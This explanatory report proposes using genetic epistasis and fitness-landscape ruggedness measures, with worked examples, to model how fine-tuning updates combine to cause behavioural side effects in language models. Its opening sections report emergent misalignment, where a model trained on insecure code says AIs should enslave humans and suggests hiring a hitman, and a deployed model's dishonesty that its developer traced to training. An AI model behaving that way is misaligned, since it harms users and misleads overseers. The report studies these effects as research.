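# Epistasis and landscape ruggedness as models for the behavioural side effects of fine-tuning

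## What are fine-tuning side effects, and why compare updates with mutations?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers fine-tune language models to turn them into assistants or to make them better at a particular job, such as programming. Fine-tuning often also changes behaviour outside its purpose, and these changes are called side effects. They are hard to predict, whether they come from a single dataset or from combining several pieces of training in one model.

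Geneticists face a similar problem. One mutation can alter several traits of an organism, and two mutations that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Evolutionary biologists have exact measures of how mutations combine. Researchers might also be able to use these measures to describe, and perhaps predict, what happens when several changes to a language model combine.

### Emergent misalignment

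The best-known side effect came from training a model to write insecure code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the answer contained only code with a security vulnerability, with no comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on tasks kept back for testing.

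The fine-tuned model also behaved unexpectedly on questions that had nothing to do with code. When asked for its philosophical thoughts about AI, it answered that AIs should enslave humans. When a user was fed up with their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. To measure this behaviour, Betley and colleagues sampled many answers to eight open-ended questions. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar automated check removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

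They also trained three kinds of control model. One had very similar training, but on secure code. Another learned to stop refusing harmful requests, as in a typical fine-tuning "jailbreak". The third learned from the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for instance for teaching. None of the controls showed similar misalignment. The third is the most informative because only the requests in its training data differed. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than their content. A referee for *Nature*, which published the article, was unconvinced, and argued in the *Peer Review File* that an innocent request might act as a strong benign cue that overrides the generalisation.

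Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue number sequences under an instruction to be evil, deleted the instruction, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the 14,927 sequences that remained. This model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the format of the question resembled the training data. The rate of misaligned answers also varies widely between models, from nearly zero in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1.

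The general size of the effect is much less clear. The same referee pointed out that misalignment dropped on other questions fixed in advance, to about 3% or less for every model in the draft except GPT-4o. The 20% rate therefore applies only to eight selected questions and one model. The finding rests on the contrast with the original model and the controls, which is hard to explain away. The referee also disliked the word "emergent", which has another meaning in the study of complex systems, and thought the result was less surprising than presented, since earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity governs refusal.

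### A case from a deployed model

Side effects also occur in ordinary product development. In the system card (safety document) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, had training focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8.

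The outside firm Andon Labs then ran Opus 4.8 through Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an AI manages a retail business. It found no clear instances of the concerning conduct seen in earlier models. But the model also earned less, because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. The same training had apparently produced both the concerning conduct and the better business performance, so removing it removed both. The LessWrong commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* conjectures that the removal also explains why the model became somewhat easier to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it reads.

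This is weaker evidence than the insecure-code experiment. Anthropic gives no rates for the dishonesty it attributes to the training, and the card does not present Opus 4.8 as a copy of Opus 4.7 without that training. It is also slightly unclear what the training was. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a business skill dataset, whereas Anthropic mentions only "training" and "training environments". The case does show that a developer took a side effect seriously enough to give up a useful skill. Ye and colleagues list stranger examples from research, including one in which training on outdated bird names leads a model to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. They have since generated thousands of such datasets automatically.

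### Weights, adapters and merged models

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) it uses to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts these weights a little at a time so that the predictions fit the training text better. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment with different text, starting from weights that already work.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so developers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, whose product the model adds to the original weights. These matrices form an adapter, a small file that developers can attach to the model or remove. Even such a small change can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues cite later work that produced emergent misalignment with a single adapter of the lowest possible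 rank.

Whether or not fine-tuning used an adapter, subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights gives a task vector, a list of how much each weight changed. Adding the task vector to the base model's weights restores the fine-tuned model. One can also add half of it, or add it together with the task vector from another fine-tuning run.

That last operation is a form of model merging, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one model without further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why merging works, which matters for the comparison with genetics. The units in a layer of a neural network have no fixed order, so shuffling them and rearranging their connections to match leaves the network's output unchanged. Two networks trained separately from scratch will therefore store similar functions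 in different places, and averaging their weights usually produces a network that performs badly. Models fine-tuned from the same base keep its arrangement, so a given weight plays roughly the same part in each. They also tend to stay close together, in a region of weight space where the models between them still perform well. Task vectors are comparable only because they are all measured from the same base model.

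Adding a task vector and adding a dataset to the training are different operations, but both add something to a base model. In this report, "update" means either one when the experimenter treats it as a single unit.

### Mutations and fitness landscapes

A mutation is likewise a change relative to a reference DNA sequence. If a biologist studies five mutations, an organism's genotype is the list of those it carries. The phenotype is a trait that results from the genotype, such as drug resistance. Fitness, roughly the rate at which the organism reproduces, is the phenotype that evolution acts on most directly.

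In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed thinking of fitness as height in a terrain. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines a fitness landscape as a map from a discrete set of genotypes to fitness, or to a phenotype that stands in for it. Neighbouring genotypes differ by one mutation. In the simplest landscape the effects of mutations add up, so each mutation changes fitness by the same amount whatever other mutations the organism carries. This landscape has a single peak, and every step towards it leads uphill.

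Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. Sometimes only the size of the effect changes, but in sign epistasis its direction changes too. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a mutation from B to D at one position, which is beneficial when another position carries A and harmful when that position carries C. A landscape with many such reversals can have several peaks separated by valleys, in which case biologists call it rugged.

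Pleiotropy, by contrast, means that one mutation affects several traits, as when a change in a single gene alters both an animal's coat and its hearing.

| In genetics | In fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| Reference genome | Base model |
| Mutation | Update (a task vector or a training dataset) |
| Genotype | Which updates the model contains |
| Phenotype | A measured behaviour, such as the rate of dishonest answers |
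| Fitness landscape | The behaviour score of every combination of updates |
| Pleiotropy | One update changes several behaviours |
| Epistasis | An update's effect depends on the other updates present |

### Two ways to be unpredictable

People who call fine-tuning unpredictable may have either pleiotropy or epistasis in mind, and the two call for different experiments.

Emergent misalignment is a case of pleiotropy. A single update, from training on one dataset, changed both how the model writes code and how it talks about marriage and world government. One hypothesis that Betley and colleagues discuss is that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so training that strengthens such a feature for code strengthens it everywhere. They also checked whether the intended effect and the side effect appear at different times, by testing Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open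 model from Alibaba, every ten training steps. Models trained on secure and on insecure code could be told apart by their coding somewhat earlier than by their misalignment, but the coding kept improving after that. Betley and colleagues conclude that simply stopping training early is not a promising remedy.

Epistasis requires at least two updates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model deceives the user in 1% of test conversations. Update A alone raises the rate to 3%, and update B alone raises it to 4%. If the effects add up, a model with both updates will deceive the user in 6% of conversations. If the actual rate is 30%, or 1%, the difference from 6% is epistasis.

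An update may change fifty behaviours without interacting with other updates, in which case one careful set of tests on that update is enough. Another pair of updates may affect only one behaviour and yet interact strongly on it. Twenty updates allow more than a million combinations. If their effects on a behaviour simply add up, a developer who has tested the base model and each update alone (21 models) can calculate all the rest. With strong epistasis, the developer may learn little from those 21 tests about the model that the company ships.

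In the Opus 4.7 case, Anthropic describes training with two aims, business skill and robustness against adversaries, and attributes the dishonesty to the training as a whole. This does not show whether the two parts interacted. Testing that would require four models: one trained with neither part, two with one part each, and one with both.

Betley and colleagues come close to such a four-way comparison, though for another purpose. They fine-tuned two versions of the Qwen coding model, a base version and one already trained further as an assistant, on secure and on insecure code. The base version answers every question with code after this fine-tuning, so they placed the test questions inside a web-programming task. Insecure code led to misaligned answers in both versions, and at a higher rate in the base version. That looks like epistasis between the insecure code and the earlier assistant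 training. The evidence is only suggestive, because in this setting it is hard to tell a misaligned answer from insecure code (one answer was a script that pops up the words "join my cult"), and Betley and colleagues advise caution about the absolute numbers.

The biological measures mainly address epistasis. They describe how updates combine to affect a behaviour that someone has already chosen to measure. They don't identify which behaviours to test for, such as whether a coding model will describe plans for ruling the world.

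### The standing of the comparison

The comparison is so far mostly a proposal. Two brief preprint searches in late 2026 found no work that applies epistasis or ruggedness statistics directly to fine-tuning or model merging, though a more thorough search might. Papers can also use evolutionary terms without making this comparison. Ye and colleagues, for example, use "fitness" and "mutation" to describe an automated search in which a language model edits descriptions of datasets and keeps the versions that score best. They use evolution as a search method, not as a way to measure how updates combine.

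Statistics and machine learning have their own terms for effects like epistasis. Statisticians call any departure from additive effects an interaction. Researchers who merge models study interference, the loss on one task caused by adding an update made for another. Those who train on several tasks at once study transfer, the gain or loss on one task from training on another. These quantities overlap with epistasis but are not identical to it. If an update for French lowers a model's arithmetic score by five points, whether or not the model also contains an update for arithmetic, the French update is pleiotropic and causes interference, but there is no epistasis. Many published figures on interference combine pleiotropy and epistasis, and separating them requires testing each update alone on every task.

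The measures can be used outside biology, at least in principle, because they require only a set of discrete changes and a measurable result, and fine-tuning provides both. *Epistatic pathways in evolvable mechanical networks* (2024) reports epistasis in simple physical structures. In one example, nine changes separate a network tuned for one response from a network tuned for the opposite response, and the study maps every order in which the changes can occur. Without epistasis, each change would shift the response by the same amount whenever it occurred, but the shifts depended on the order.

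Other parts of the theory fit less well. Much of the work that Srivastava and colleagues review concerns how a population under natural selection moves uphill one mutation at a time, and whether it gets stuck on a low peak. Developers can instead add several updates at once or remove one. They can also apply half of a task vector, which a genotype that records only the presence or absence of each mutation can't represent. Even biologists have no single agreed way to quantify ruggedness, so anyone who calls a language model's landscape rugged has to specify which measure they used.

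## How is epistasis defined and measured?

Every measure of ruggedness depends on how mutations interact, and for two mutations biologists have a standard formula. Write 1 for a mutation that is present and 0 for one that is absent, so that f(10) is the score of the genotype with only the first mutation. The epistasis between the two mutations is then

e = f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00)

The first mutation changes the score by f(10) − f(00) on its own and by f(11) − f(01) when the second mutation is present. The difference between these two effects is e. Swapping the mutations gives the same number, so e is a property of the pair. For the deception rates invented earlier, e is 30 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 24 percentage points.

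The formula assumes that independent effects add up, and *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) points out that this assumption needs a justification. Thermodynamics provides one for the binding energy between two proteins. Biologists usually take the logarithm of fitness before applying the formula, as in *Epistasis and constraints in fitness landscapes* (Ferretti, Weinreich and colleagues, 2015). We have no comparable theory for a language model's rate of dishonest answers, and an interaction measured on one scale can disappear on another.

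### Magnitude, sign and reciprocal sign epistasis

Weinreich, Watson and Chao (2005), in *Sign Epistasis and Genetic Constraint on Evolutionary Trajectories*, introduced the term sign epistasis and contrasted it with magnitude epistasis, in which only the size of the effect changes. In reciprocal sign epistasis, each of two mutations reverses the effect of the other. Here is an invented case of each, with a score where higher is better:

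| Type | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Effect of A without B, with B | Effect of B without A, with A | e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 14 | 13 | 17 | +4, +4 | +3, +3 | 0 |
| Magnitude | 10 | 14 | 13 | 20 | +4, +7 | +3, +6 | +3 |
| Sign | 10 | 14 | 12 | 13 | +4, +1 | +2, −1 | −3 |
| Reciprocal sign | 10 | 8 | 7 | 13 | −2, +6 | −3, +5 | +8 |

The presence of B changes the effect of A by e, so the effect of A reverses only if e has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude. In the sign epistasis row, an interaction of −3 reverses the effect of B, which is +2 alone, but not that of A, which is +4. An interaction of a given size therefore reverses the effects of weak mutations more easily than those of strong ones. Similarly, a small side effect of a fine-tuning update would be easier to reverse than a large one.

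Weinreich, Watson and Chao give an example from HIV. One mutation in the virus's protease enzyme lowers the virus's resistance to the drug saquinavir, but raises it if the virus also carries either or both of two other mutations.

To find reversals in data, one can multiply a mutation's effect without the other mutation by its effect with it. A negative product means the sign has changed. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) applies this test to every pair of mutations in every genotype. Effects close to zero often change sign through measurement error alone, so Ferretti and colleagues suggest counting an effect as zero unless it exceeds a tolerance larger than that error. Reversals matter for ruggedness because a landscape can have several peaks only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis.

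### Three mutations and more

L mutations can be combined into 2^L genotypes, so three mutations give eight genotypes and ten give 1,024. If the mutations' effects were additive, most of these genotypes would not need to be measured, but if each genotype's fitness is random and unrelated to the others', all 1,024 do, as Bank (2022) notes in *Epistasis and Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes*.

The invented landscape below has three mutations, A, B and C, one for each digit of the genotype. The mutations could equally be three updates to a language model, with the score measuring some desirable behaviour.

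| Mutations present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genotype | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
| Score | 10 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 19 |

From a starting value of 10, A alone adds 4, B alone adds 3 and C alone adds 2. Without C, the interaction between A and B is 20 − 14 − 13 + 10 = +3. With C, it is 19 − 16 − 15 + 12 = 0. C therefore changes the interaction by −3, which is the third-order epistasis. The other pairs give the same number. A and C interact only when B is present, and B and C only when A is present, and in both cases the interaction is −3. So a pair that shows no interaction in the starting genotype may still take part in a higher-order one.

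Adding the three single effects to the starting score predicts 10 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 19 for the triple, which is exactly right, but only because the pairwise +3 and the third-order −3 cancel. Someone who had also measured all the pairs, and included the +3 between A and B, would have more data but make a worse prediction of 22.

Szendro, Schenk and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes*, warn of a similar problem with averages. Biologists have often plotted the average fitness of all genotypes with the same number of mutations against that number. The points can lie on a straight line even when individual mutations interact, because positive and negative interactions cancel in the averages. A plot of merged models' average score against the number of merged updates would have the same weakness.

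C also shows sign epistasis. It adds 2 to the starting genotype and to the genotypes with only A or only B, but subtracts 1 when A and B are both present. Testing C alone and in pairs would not reveal this reversal.

### Terms measured from one starting genotype

With three mutations one can still go through the interactions by hand. For larger numbers there are two standard ways to break a landscape down into single effects, pairwise interactions and so on. One of them measures everything from a chosen starting genotype, or reference, usually the unmutated one. Biochemists use this method to study how parts of a protein cooperate. For a set S of mutations, the reference-based term is

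m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × f(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. |S| is the number of mutations in S, and f(T) is the score of the genotype that carries exactly the mutations in T. Mathematicians know this calculation as Möbius inversion. In practice, one takes the score with all the mutations in S, subtracts the scores with one of them missing, adds those with two missing, and continues with alternating signs. For A, B and C together:

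m(ABC) = 19 − (20 + 16 + 15) + (14 + 13 + 12) − 10 = −3

A genotype's score is the sum of the terms for every subset of its mutations. The triple mutant's score, for example, is 10 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 0 + 0 − 3 = 19. Eight scores produce eight terms, so the calculation loses no information.

The terms depend on the choice of reference genotype. Suppose the starting point had been the genotype with A and B, which scores 20. The possible changes are then to remove A (−7), remove B (−6) or add C (−1). Every pair of these changes interacts by +3, whereas only one pair interacted from the original starting point. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) objects to reference-based analysis partly for this reason, since the same protein can look simple or complex depending on which version the biologist uses as the reference.

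They also object that it is sensitive to noise. A term for k mutations combines 2^k measurements, and their errors accumulate. If each score in the example has an independent standard error of 0.5, the third-order term has a standard error of about 1.4 (0.5 × √8), so the estimate of −3 is only about two standard errors from zero. Measuring interactions among four or five updates this way would require very precise behaviour scores.

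### Terms averaged over all backgrounds

The other method averages each effect over all backgrounds, meaning every combination of the remaining mutations, rather than measuring it from one starting genotype. A adds 4 to the starting genotype, 7 if B is present, 4 if C is present and 4 if both are, so its average effect is 4.75. The average effects of B and C are 3.75 and 1.25. The interaction between A and B is +3 without C and 0 with it, which gives an average of +1.5. The third-order term involves all three mutations, so there are none left to average over and it is −3 in both methods.

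The Walsh-Hadamard transform calculates all these averages at once. Code each mutation as x = +1 if it is present and x = −1 if it is absent. The Walsh coefficient of a set S is

w(S) = (1/2^L) × Σ f(g) × (the product of x over the mutations in S)

This time the sum runs over all 2^L genotypes g. For the pair A and B, genotypes with both mutations or neither count as positive and the others as negative:

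w(AB) = (20 + 19 + 10 + 12 − 14 − 16 − 13 − 15) / 8 = 0.375

This coefficient is a quarter of the average interaction of 1.5. Each mutation changes x by two units, from −1 to +1, so the average effect of k mutations is 2^k times their Walsh coefficient.

Conventions for the signs and scale of epistatic coefficients differ, which can cause confusion. Weinreich, Lan and colleagues (2013), in *Should evolutionary geneticists worry about higher-order epistasis?*, give an absent mutation the value +1, which reverses the sign of every odd-order coefficient. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan correct the signs and rescale the coefficients with a further matrix. Park and colleagues found this kind of analysis less accurate than their own. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, traced the discrepancy to a scaling factor, since coefficients that are 2^k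 times larger have errors 2^k times larger too.

Averaging can reverse a mutation's apparent effect. Poelwijk and colleagues analysed three mutations that affect how tightly the protein PSD95 binds a short peptide. One of them, in the peptide, weakens binding by 2.22 kcal/mol in the original pair. When one of the protein mutations is also present, the peptide mutation strengthens binding by 1.54 kcal/mol. Averaged over all four combinations of the other two mutations, it strengthens binding slightly, by 0.41 kcal/mol. Poelwijk and colleagues conclude that the peptide mutation is not a general cause of weak binding, and that its effect depends on the protein's mutations. That seems right, but anyone working with the original protein would still need the figure of 2.22 kcal/mol.

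An average can also hide an interaction completely. The 2013 review by Weinreich and colleagues analyses the melting temperatures of eight versions of lysozyme, an enzyme from bird eggs. The interaction between two of the mutations is −0.3 °C without the third mutation and +0.3 °C with it, so its average is zero. These differences are small and may be noise, but larger ones would cancel in the same way.

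### Converting one set of terms into the other

Both methods describe the same landscape, and each set of terms can be calculated from the other. To get the average effect of a set of mutations, start with its reference-based term. Add half of each term that includes one further mutation, a quarter of each term that includes two, and so on. The average interaction between A and B, for example, is 3 + (−3)/2 = 1.5, and the average effect of C is 2 + (0 + 0)/2 + (−3)/4 = 1.25. The halves appear because each further mutation is present in half of the backgrounds. As a formula for the Walsh coefficients, with the sum running over every set S that contains T:

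w(T) = Σ m(S) / 2^|S|

In the opposite direction, over the same sets:

m(T) = 2^|T| × Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × w(S)

The eight scores of the example give these terms:

| Mutations | Reference-based term | Average effect | Walsh coefficient | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 14.875 (mean score) | 14.875 | – |
| A | 4 | 4.75 | 2.375 | 55.8% |
| B | 3 | 3.75 | 1.875 | 34.8% |
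| C | 2 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 3.9% |
| A, B | 3 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.4% |
| A, C | 0 | −1.5 | −0.375 | 1.4% |
| B, C | 0 | −1.5 | −0.375 | 1.4% |
| A, B, C | −3 | −3 | −0.375 | 1.4% |

### The share of variance at each order

The last column can be calculated because the squared Walsh coefficients, leaving out the mean, add up to the variance of the scores over all genotypes. *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (2011) describes this as the equivalent of Parseval's theorem for Fourier transforms. Reference-based terms don't have this property. The share at a given order is the sum of the squared coefficients for all sets of that size, divided by the total variance. Szendro and colleagues note that this is the same as an analysis of variance.

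The variance in the example is 10.11. The single effects account for 9.55 of it (94%), the three pairwise interactions for 4%, and the third-order interaction for 1%.

The additive share needs a baseline, because a straight-line fit captures some of the variation even in random scores. In Szendro and colleagues' simulated random landscapes with four mutations, the additive share is 26.7%. This is close to 4/15, since 4 of the 15 coefficients other than the mean belong to single mutations. With three mutations, the baseline is 3/7, or 43%. The example is well above this, so it is mostly additive.

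Even so, the additive part predicts the wrong best genotype. The best additive fit assigns C an effect of +1.25 in every background, so the genotype with all three mutations gets the highest score (19.75), but the actual best genotype has only A and B. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) states more generally that the share of variance at each order does not determine whether a landscape has sign epistasis. In a measured landscape of five beneficial mutations in *E. coli*, Szendro and colleagues found an additive share of 94.2%, yet in about 16% of the cases they examined, at least one mutation of a pair reversed its effect.

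A high additive share can also be misleading when two mutations do nothing alone. Dupic, Phillips and Desai give an example in which the score is 1 if both mutations are present and 0 otherwise. Measured from the unmutated genotype, the single effects are zero and the interaction is 1. But when each mutation's effect is averaged over backgrounds with and without the other mutation, it is positive, because the mutation raises the score when the other is present. The additive share of the variance is then two thirds, the same as expected from random scores. A side effect that appears only when two updates are combined could therefore look mostly additive by this measure.

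The opposite extreme is a parity landscape, in which the score depends only on whether the number of mutations is odd or even, so all of its variance belongs to the highest-order interaction. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) uses such artificial landscapes to check that its method finds interactions of a known order before applying it to measurements of a real protein. Anyone who adapts these measures to language models could run the same check.

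### Disagreement about higher-order epistasis

Biologists disagree about how much higher-order epistasis matters, partly because they measure it differently. In their 2013 review, Weinreich and colleagues calculated the average effects at every order for 14 published systems. In almost every system, the higher-order effects were on average at least as large as the pairwise ones. But converting a Walsh coefficient of order k to an effect multiplies it by 2^k, and its square by 4^k, so this measure gives more weight to high orders. Weinreich and colleagues note that in random landscapes the mean squared effect rises exponentially with order. In the example above, the squared third-order effect is 9 and the mean squared pairwise effect is 2.25, although the pairwise interactions together account for three times as much of the variance as the third-order one.

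The difference is larger in a potassium channel that Poelwijk and colleagues analysed, with four mutations that change the energy needed to open it. The average effects have a mean size below 2 at each of the first three orders, and the fourth-order effect is 19.07. Poelwijk and colleagues conclude that the fourth-order term dominates. Converting their numbers into shares of variance gives about 52% for single effects, 24% for pairs, 5% for triples and 19% for the fourth-order interaction, which is a large share for one interaction but not most of the variance.

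Park and colleagues rely on the share of variance. They reanalysed 20 protein datasets and found that single and pairwise effects explained a median of 96% of the variance after also fitting a simple nonlinear scale. They conclude that proteins are far simpler than biologists had thought. Dupic and colleagues, who had produced some of the data they reanalysed, responded to an earlier version of this work in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They do not dispute that higher-order terms explain little of the variance in many of these datasets, but argue that such terms can still be widespread and can determine which sequences of mutations evolution can follow. In their simulation with 12 mutations, the third-order terms had the same total size as the single effects, yet including them barely improved the fit.

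*Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* also corrected for a nonlinear scale and still attributed an average of 12.7% of the variation to third-order and higher terms, with a maximum of 31.0%. It warns that researchers may have published these landscapes because they were interesting. The proportions for an ordinary set of mutations are therefore uncertain, and biology offers no default value to assume for updates to a language model. Park and colleagues' measure is suitable for judging how well an additive or pairwise model predicts a typical combination, but much less suitable for judging whether one particular addition will do harm.

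### Choosing between the two methods

Poelwijk and colleagues compare the reference-based terms to a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near one point, and the averaged terms to a Fourier expansion, which describes the whole function. This suggests using reference-based terms to study genotypes close to the reference and averaged terms to study the whole landscape.

Reference-based terms suit forecasts from one known base. A developer with a base model and ten updates can test the base, each update alone and each pair, which takes 56 models instead of 1,024. The developer can then predict larger combinations by assuming that higher-order interactions are zero. In the three-mutation example, this predicts 22 for the triple instead of 19, and the error is the missing third-order term. Forecasts also tend to get worse further from the base, as more interactions affect the result.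 *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* describes estimates from a single reference as accurate near that reference but poor in other backgrounds.

Averaged terms are useful for summarising a whole landscape, for instance to check whether an update usually raises the rate of dishonest answers across many versions of a model. Calculating them exactly requires measuring every combination, which leaves none in that set to predict. They also depend on which mutations the study includes. Leaving C out of the example changes the average effect of A from 4.75 to 5.5, while its reference-based effect remains 4. Averaged terms also give equal weight to all combinations, including ones that nobody would build. Poelwijk and colleagues raise this problem for proteins, where most of the possible combinations would not work.

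When data are incomplete, researchers can average over the available backgrounds. If nobody had tested the triple in the example, the average effect of C would be +2, which would not show the reversal. Researchers can also use least squares to fit a model with terms up to a chosen order. Dupic and colleagues show that the two codings (0 and 1, or −1 and +1) then give identical predictions, so the choice affects only what the terms mean. But if two mutations always occur together in the data, like the two parts of Claude Opus 4.7's training, no fit can separate their effects.

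Dupic and colleagues recommend choosing between reference-based terms and averages according to the question. They prefer reference-based terms for an antibody that evolves from a known original sequence, because each step adds a mutation to a particular background. Averages are more relevant in a sexually reproducing population, which reshuffles its mutations. Fine-tuning usually resembles the antibody case, since the developer knows the base model and wants to know how the next update will change it.

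## What makes a fitness landscape rugged, and what does ruggedness predict?

Ruggedness describes a whole landscape with a single number, whereas the terms in the previous section describe particular sets of mutations. Measures of ruggedness agree on a landscape where the effects of mutations are purely additive, but they respond to different kinds of epistasis. The three-mutation example looks nearly smooth by some measures and fairly rugged by another.

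### Five ways to measure ruggedness

The most familiar measure of ruggedness is the number of peaks. A peak is a genotype that scores higher than all its neighbours, the genotypes one mutation away. The example has a single peak, the genotype with A and B, which scores 20 while its neighbours score 14, 13 and 19. The count depends only on how the scores rank, so magnitude epistasis never changes it. Sign epistasis often doesn't change it either. In this landscape, C reverses its effect without creating a second peak.

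The roughness-to-slope ratio, r/s, uses the scores themselves. One fits the best additive model by least squares. The slope s is the average size of the fitted effects, ignoring their signs, and the roughness r is the root-mean-square error of the fit. In the example the fitted effects are the average effects found earlier, so

s = (4.75 + 3.75 + 1.25) / 3 = 3.25

The errors of the fit, in the order of the earlier table of scores, are 0, −0.75, −0.75, +0.75, +1.5, 0, 0 and −0.75. Their squares add up to 4.5, which gives

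r = √(4.5 / 8) = 0.75 and r/s ≈ 0.23

Every kind of epistasis raises r/s, so the ratio can't show which kind is present. The ratio also depends on the number of mutations. If L mutations have effects of equal size and interactions account for a fixed share of the variance, r/s grows with the square root of L. A 10% share gives a ratio of 0.33 with four mutations and 0.67 with sixteen.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between each score and the next on a random walk that adds or removes one mutation at each step. A high value means that neighbours have similar scores. The example gives 0.29, slightly below the 0.33 of any additive landscape with three mutations. An additive landscape with ten mutations gives 0.8 (the formula is 1 − 2/L, where L is the number of mutations). A low autocorrelation may therefore only mean that the landscape has few mutations.

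Ferretti and colleagues avoid this problem by correlating effects instead of scores. Their measure, γ, compares a mutation's effect in one genotype with its effect in a neighbouring genotype, over the whole landscape:

γ = 1 − (mean of e²) / (2 × mean squared effect)

Here e is the pairwise epistasis defined earlier. γ is 1 if effects add up, about 0 if scores are random, and −1 if every mutation reverses the effect of every other. In the example the mean of e² is 4.5 and the mean squared effect is 14.4, so γ is 0.84. (The table of features in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* lists a higher γ as a sign of more ruggedness, which is the wrong way round for this definition.)

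γ can also be calculated for one mutation at a time. It is 0.91 for A, 0.86 for B and 0.31 for C, so C is the mutation whose effect depends most on the others. For a set of fine-tuning updates this breakdown would probably be more useful than the overall figure. As Ferretti and colleagues point out, though, very different landscapes can share the same γ. A random landscape has a γ of about 0, and so does one that mixes additive effects and reciprocal sign epistasis in equal parts.

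The last measure is the share of direct paths to the highest genotype that are open, meaning that the score rises at every step. Szendro and colleagues start these paths from the genotype that differs from the highest one at every mutation. In the example, the paths lead from the genotype with only C (12) to the one with A and B (20), and there are six orders in which to add A, add B and remove C. Only the two orders that remove C last are open, because removing it earlier lowers the score. So two thirds of the paths are closed, even though the landscape has one peak and a low r/s. This measure also ignores magnitude epistasis, and it needs nearly complete data. When the GraphFLA study deleted half the genotypes from simulated landscapes, the estimated accessibility of the highest peak fell from 67% to 32%, while the frequency of reciprocal sign epistasis hardly changed.

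### Why several peaks require reciprocal sign epistasis

If a landscape has two peaks and no two genotypes have the same score, it must contain reciprocal sign epistasis, meaning a square of four genotypes in which two opposite corners both score higher than the other two. To see why, take the path between the peaks whose lowest point is highest, and call that point g. The genotypes just before and after g both score higher than g and differ from each other by two mutations, so one other genotype also connects them. If it scored higher than g, the path could go through it and avoid g, which contradicts the choice of path. It must therefore score lower than g, so g and this genotype are the two low corners of the square.

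The reverse doesn't hold, because a third mutation can open a path from the lower peak on which the score rises at every step. In the reciprocal sign epistasis row of the earlier table, the scores were 10 with neither mutation, 8 with A, 7 with B and 13 with both. A third mutation, C, could score 11 alone, 12 with either A or B, and 14 with both. Adding C, then A, then B would then raise the score from 10 to 11, 12 and 14, and the landscape would have only one peak. Whether a set of updates has several peaks can therefore depend on which other updates the developer can use.

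### The NK model

Biologists often compare measured fitness landscapes with artificial ones from the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman developed in the 1980s. N is the number of sites, each in state 0 or 1, and K is the number of other sites that each site depends on. Østman's *Effects of Epistasis and Pleiotropy on Fitness Landscapes* (2013) describes each site as having a table of 2^(K+1) random numbers, one for every combination of its own state and the states of the K sites it depends on. A genotype's fitness is the average of the N entries that match its sites' current states, though some versions add or multiply the entries instead.

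With K = 1, for example, site 1 might have site 2 as its partner and the entries 0.2 for 00, 0.9 for 01, 0.7 for 10 and 0.4 for 11. Mutating site 1 then raises its entry by 0.5 if site 2 is in state 0, and lowers it by 0.5 if site 2 is in state 1. Mutating site 2 changes the entries for both sites.

When K is 0, each table has two entries and one is better whatever the state of the other sites, so the effects add up and there is one peak. When K is N − 1, every site depends on every other, so any mutation switches every table to a different entry and a genotype's score is unrelated to its neighbours' scores. This extreme, which biologists call the House of Cards, has 2^N/(N + 1) peaks on average, or about 93 among the 1,024 genotypes of ten sites. Between the extremes, Ferretti and colleagues show that γ is roughly 1 − K/(N − 1).

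K controls pleiotropy as well as epistasis, because a mutation changes more fitness contributions when more sites depend on the mutated site. Østman expects pleiotropy and epistasis to be largely separate in real organisms. In his simulations with 20 sites and populations of 5,000, the fitness that populations reached rose until K was about 5 and then declined. The highest peak in an NK landscape gets higher as K increases, and the populations still benefited from this when the landscape was moderately rugged.

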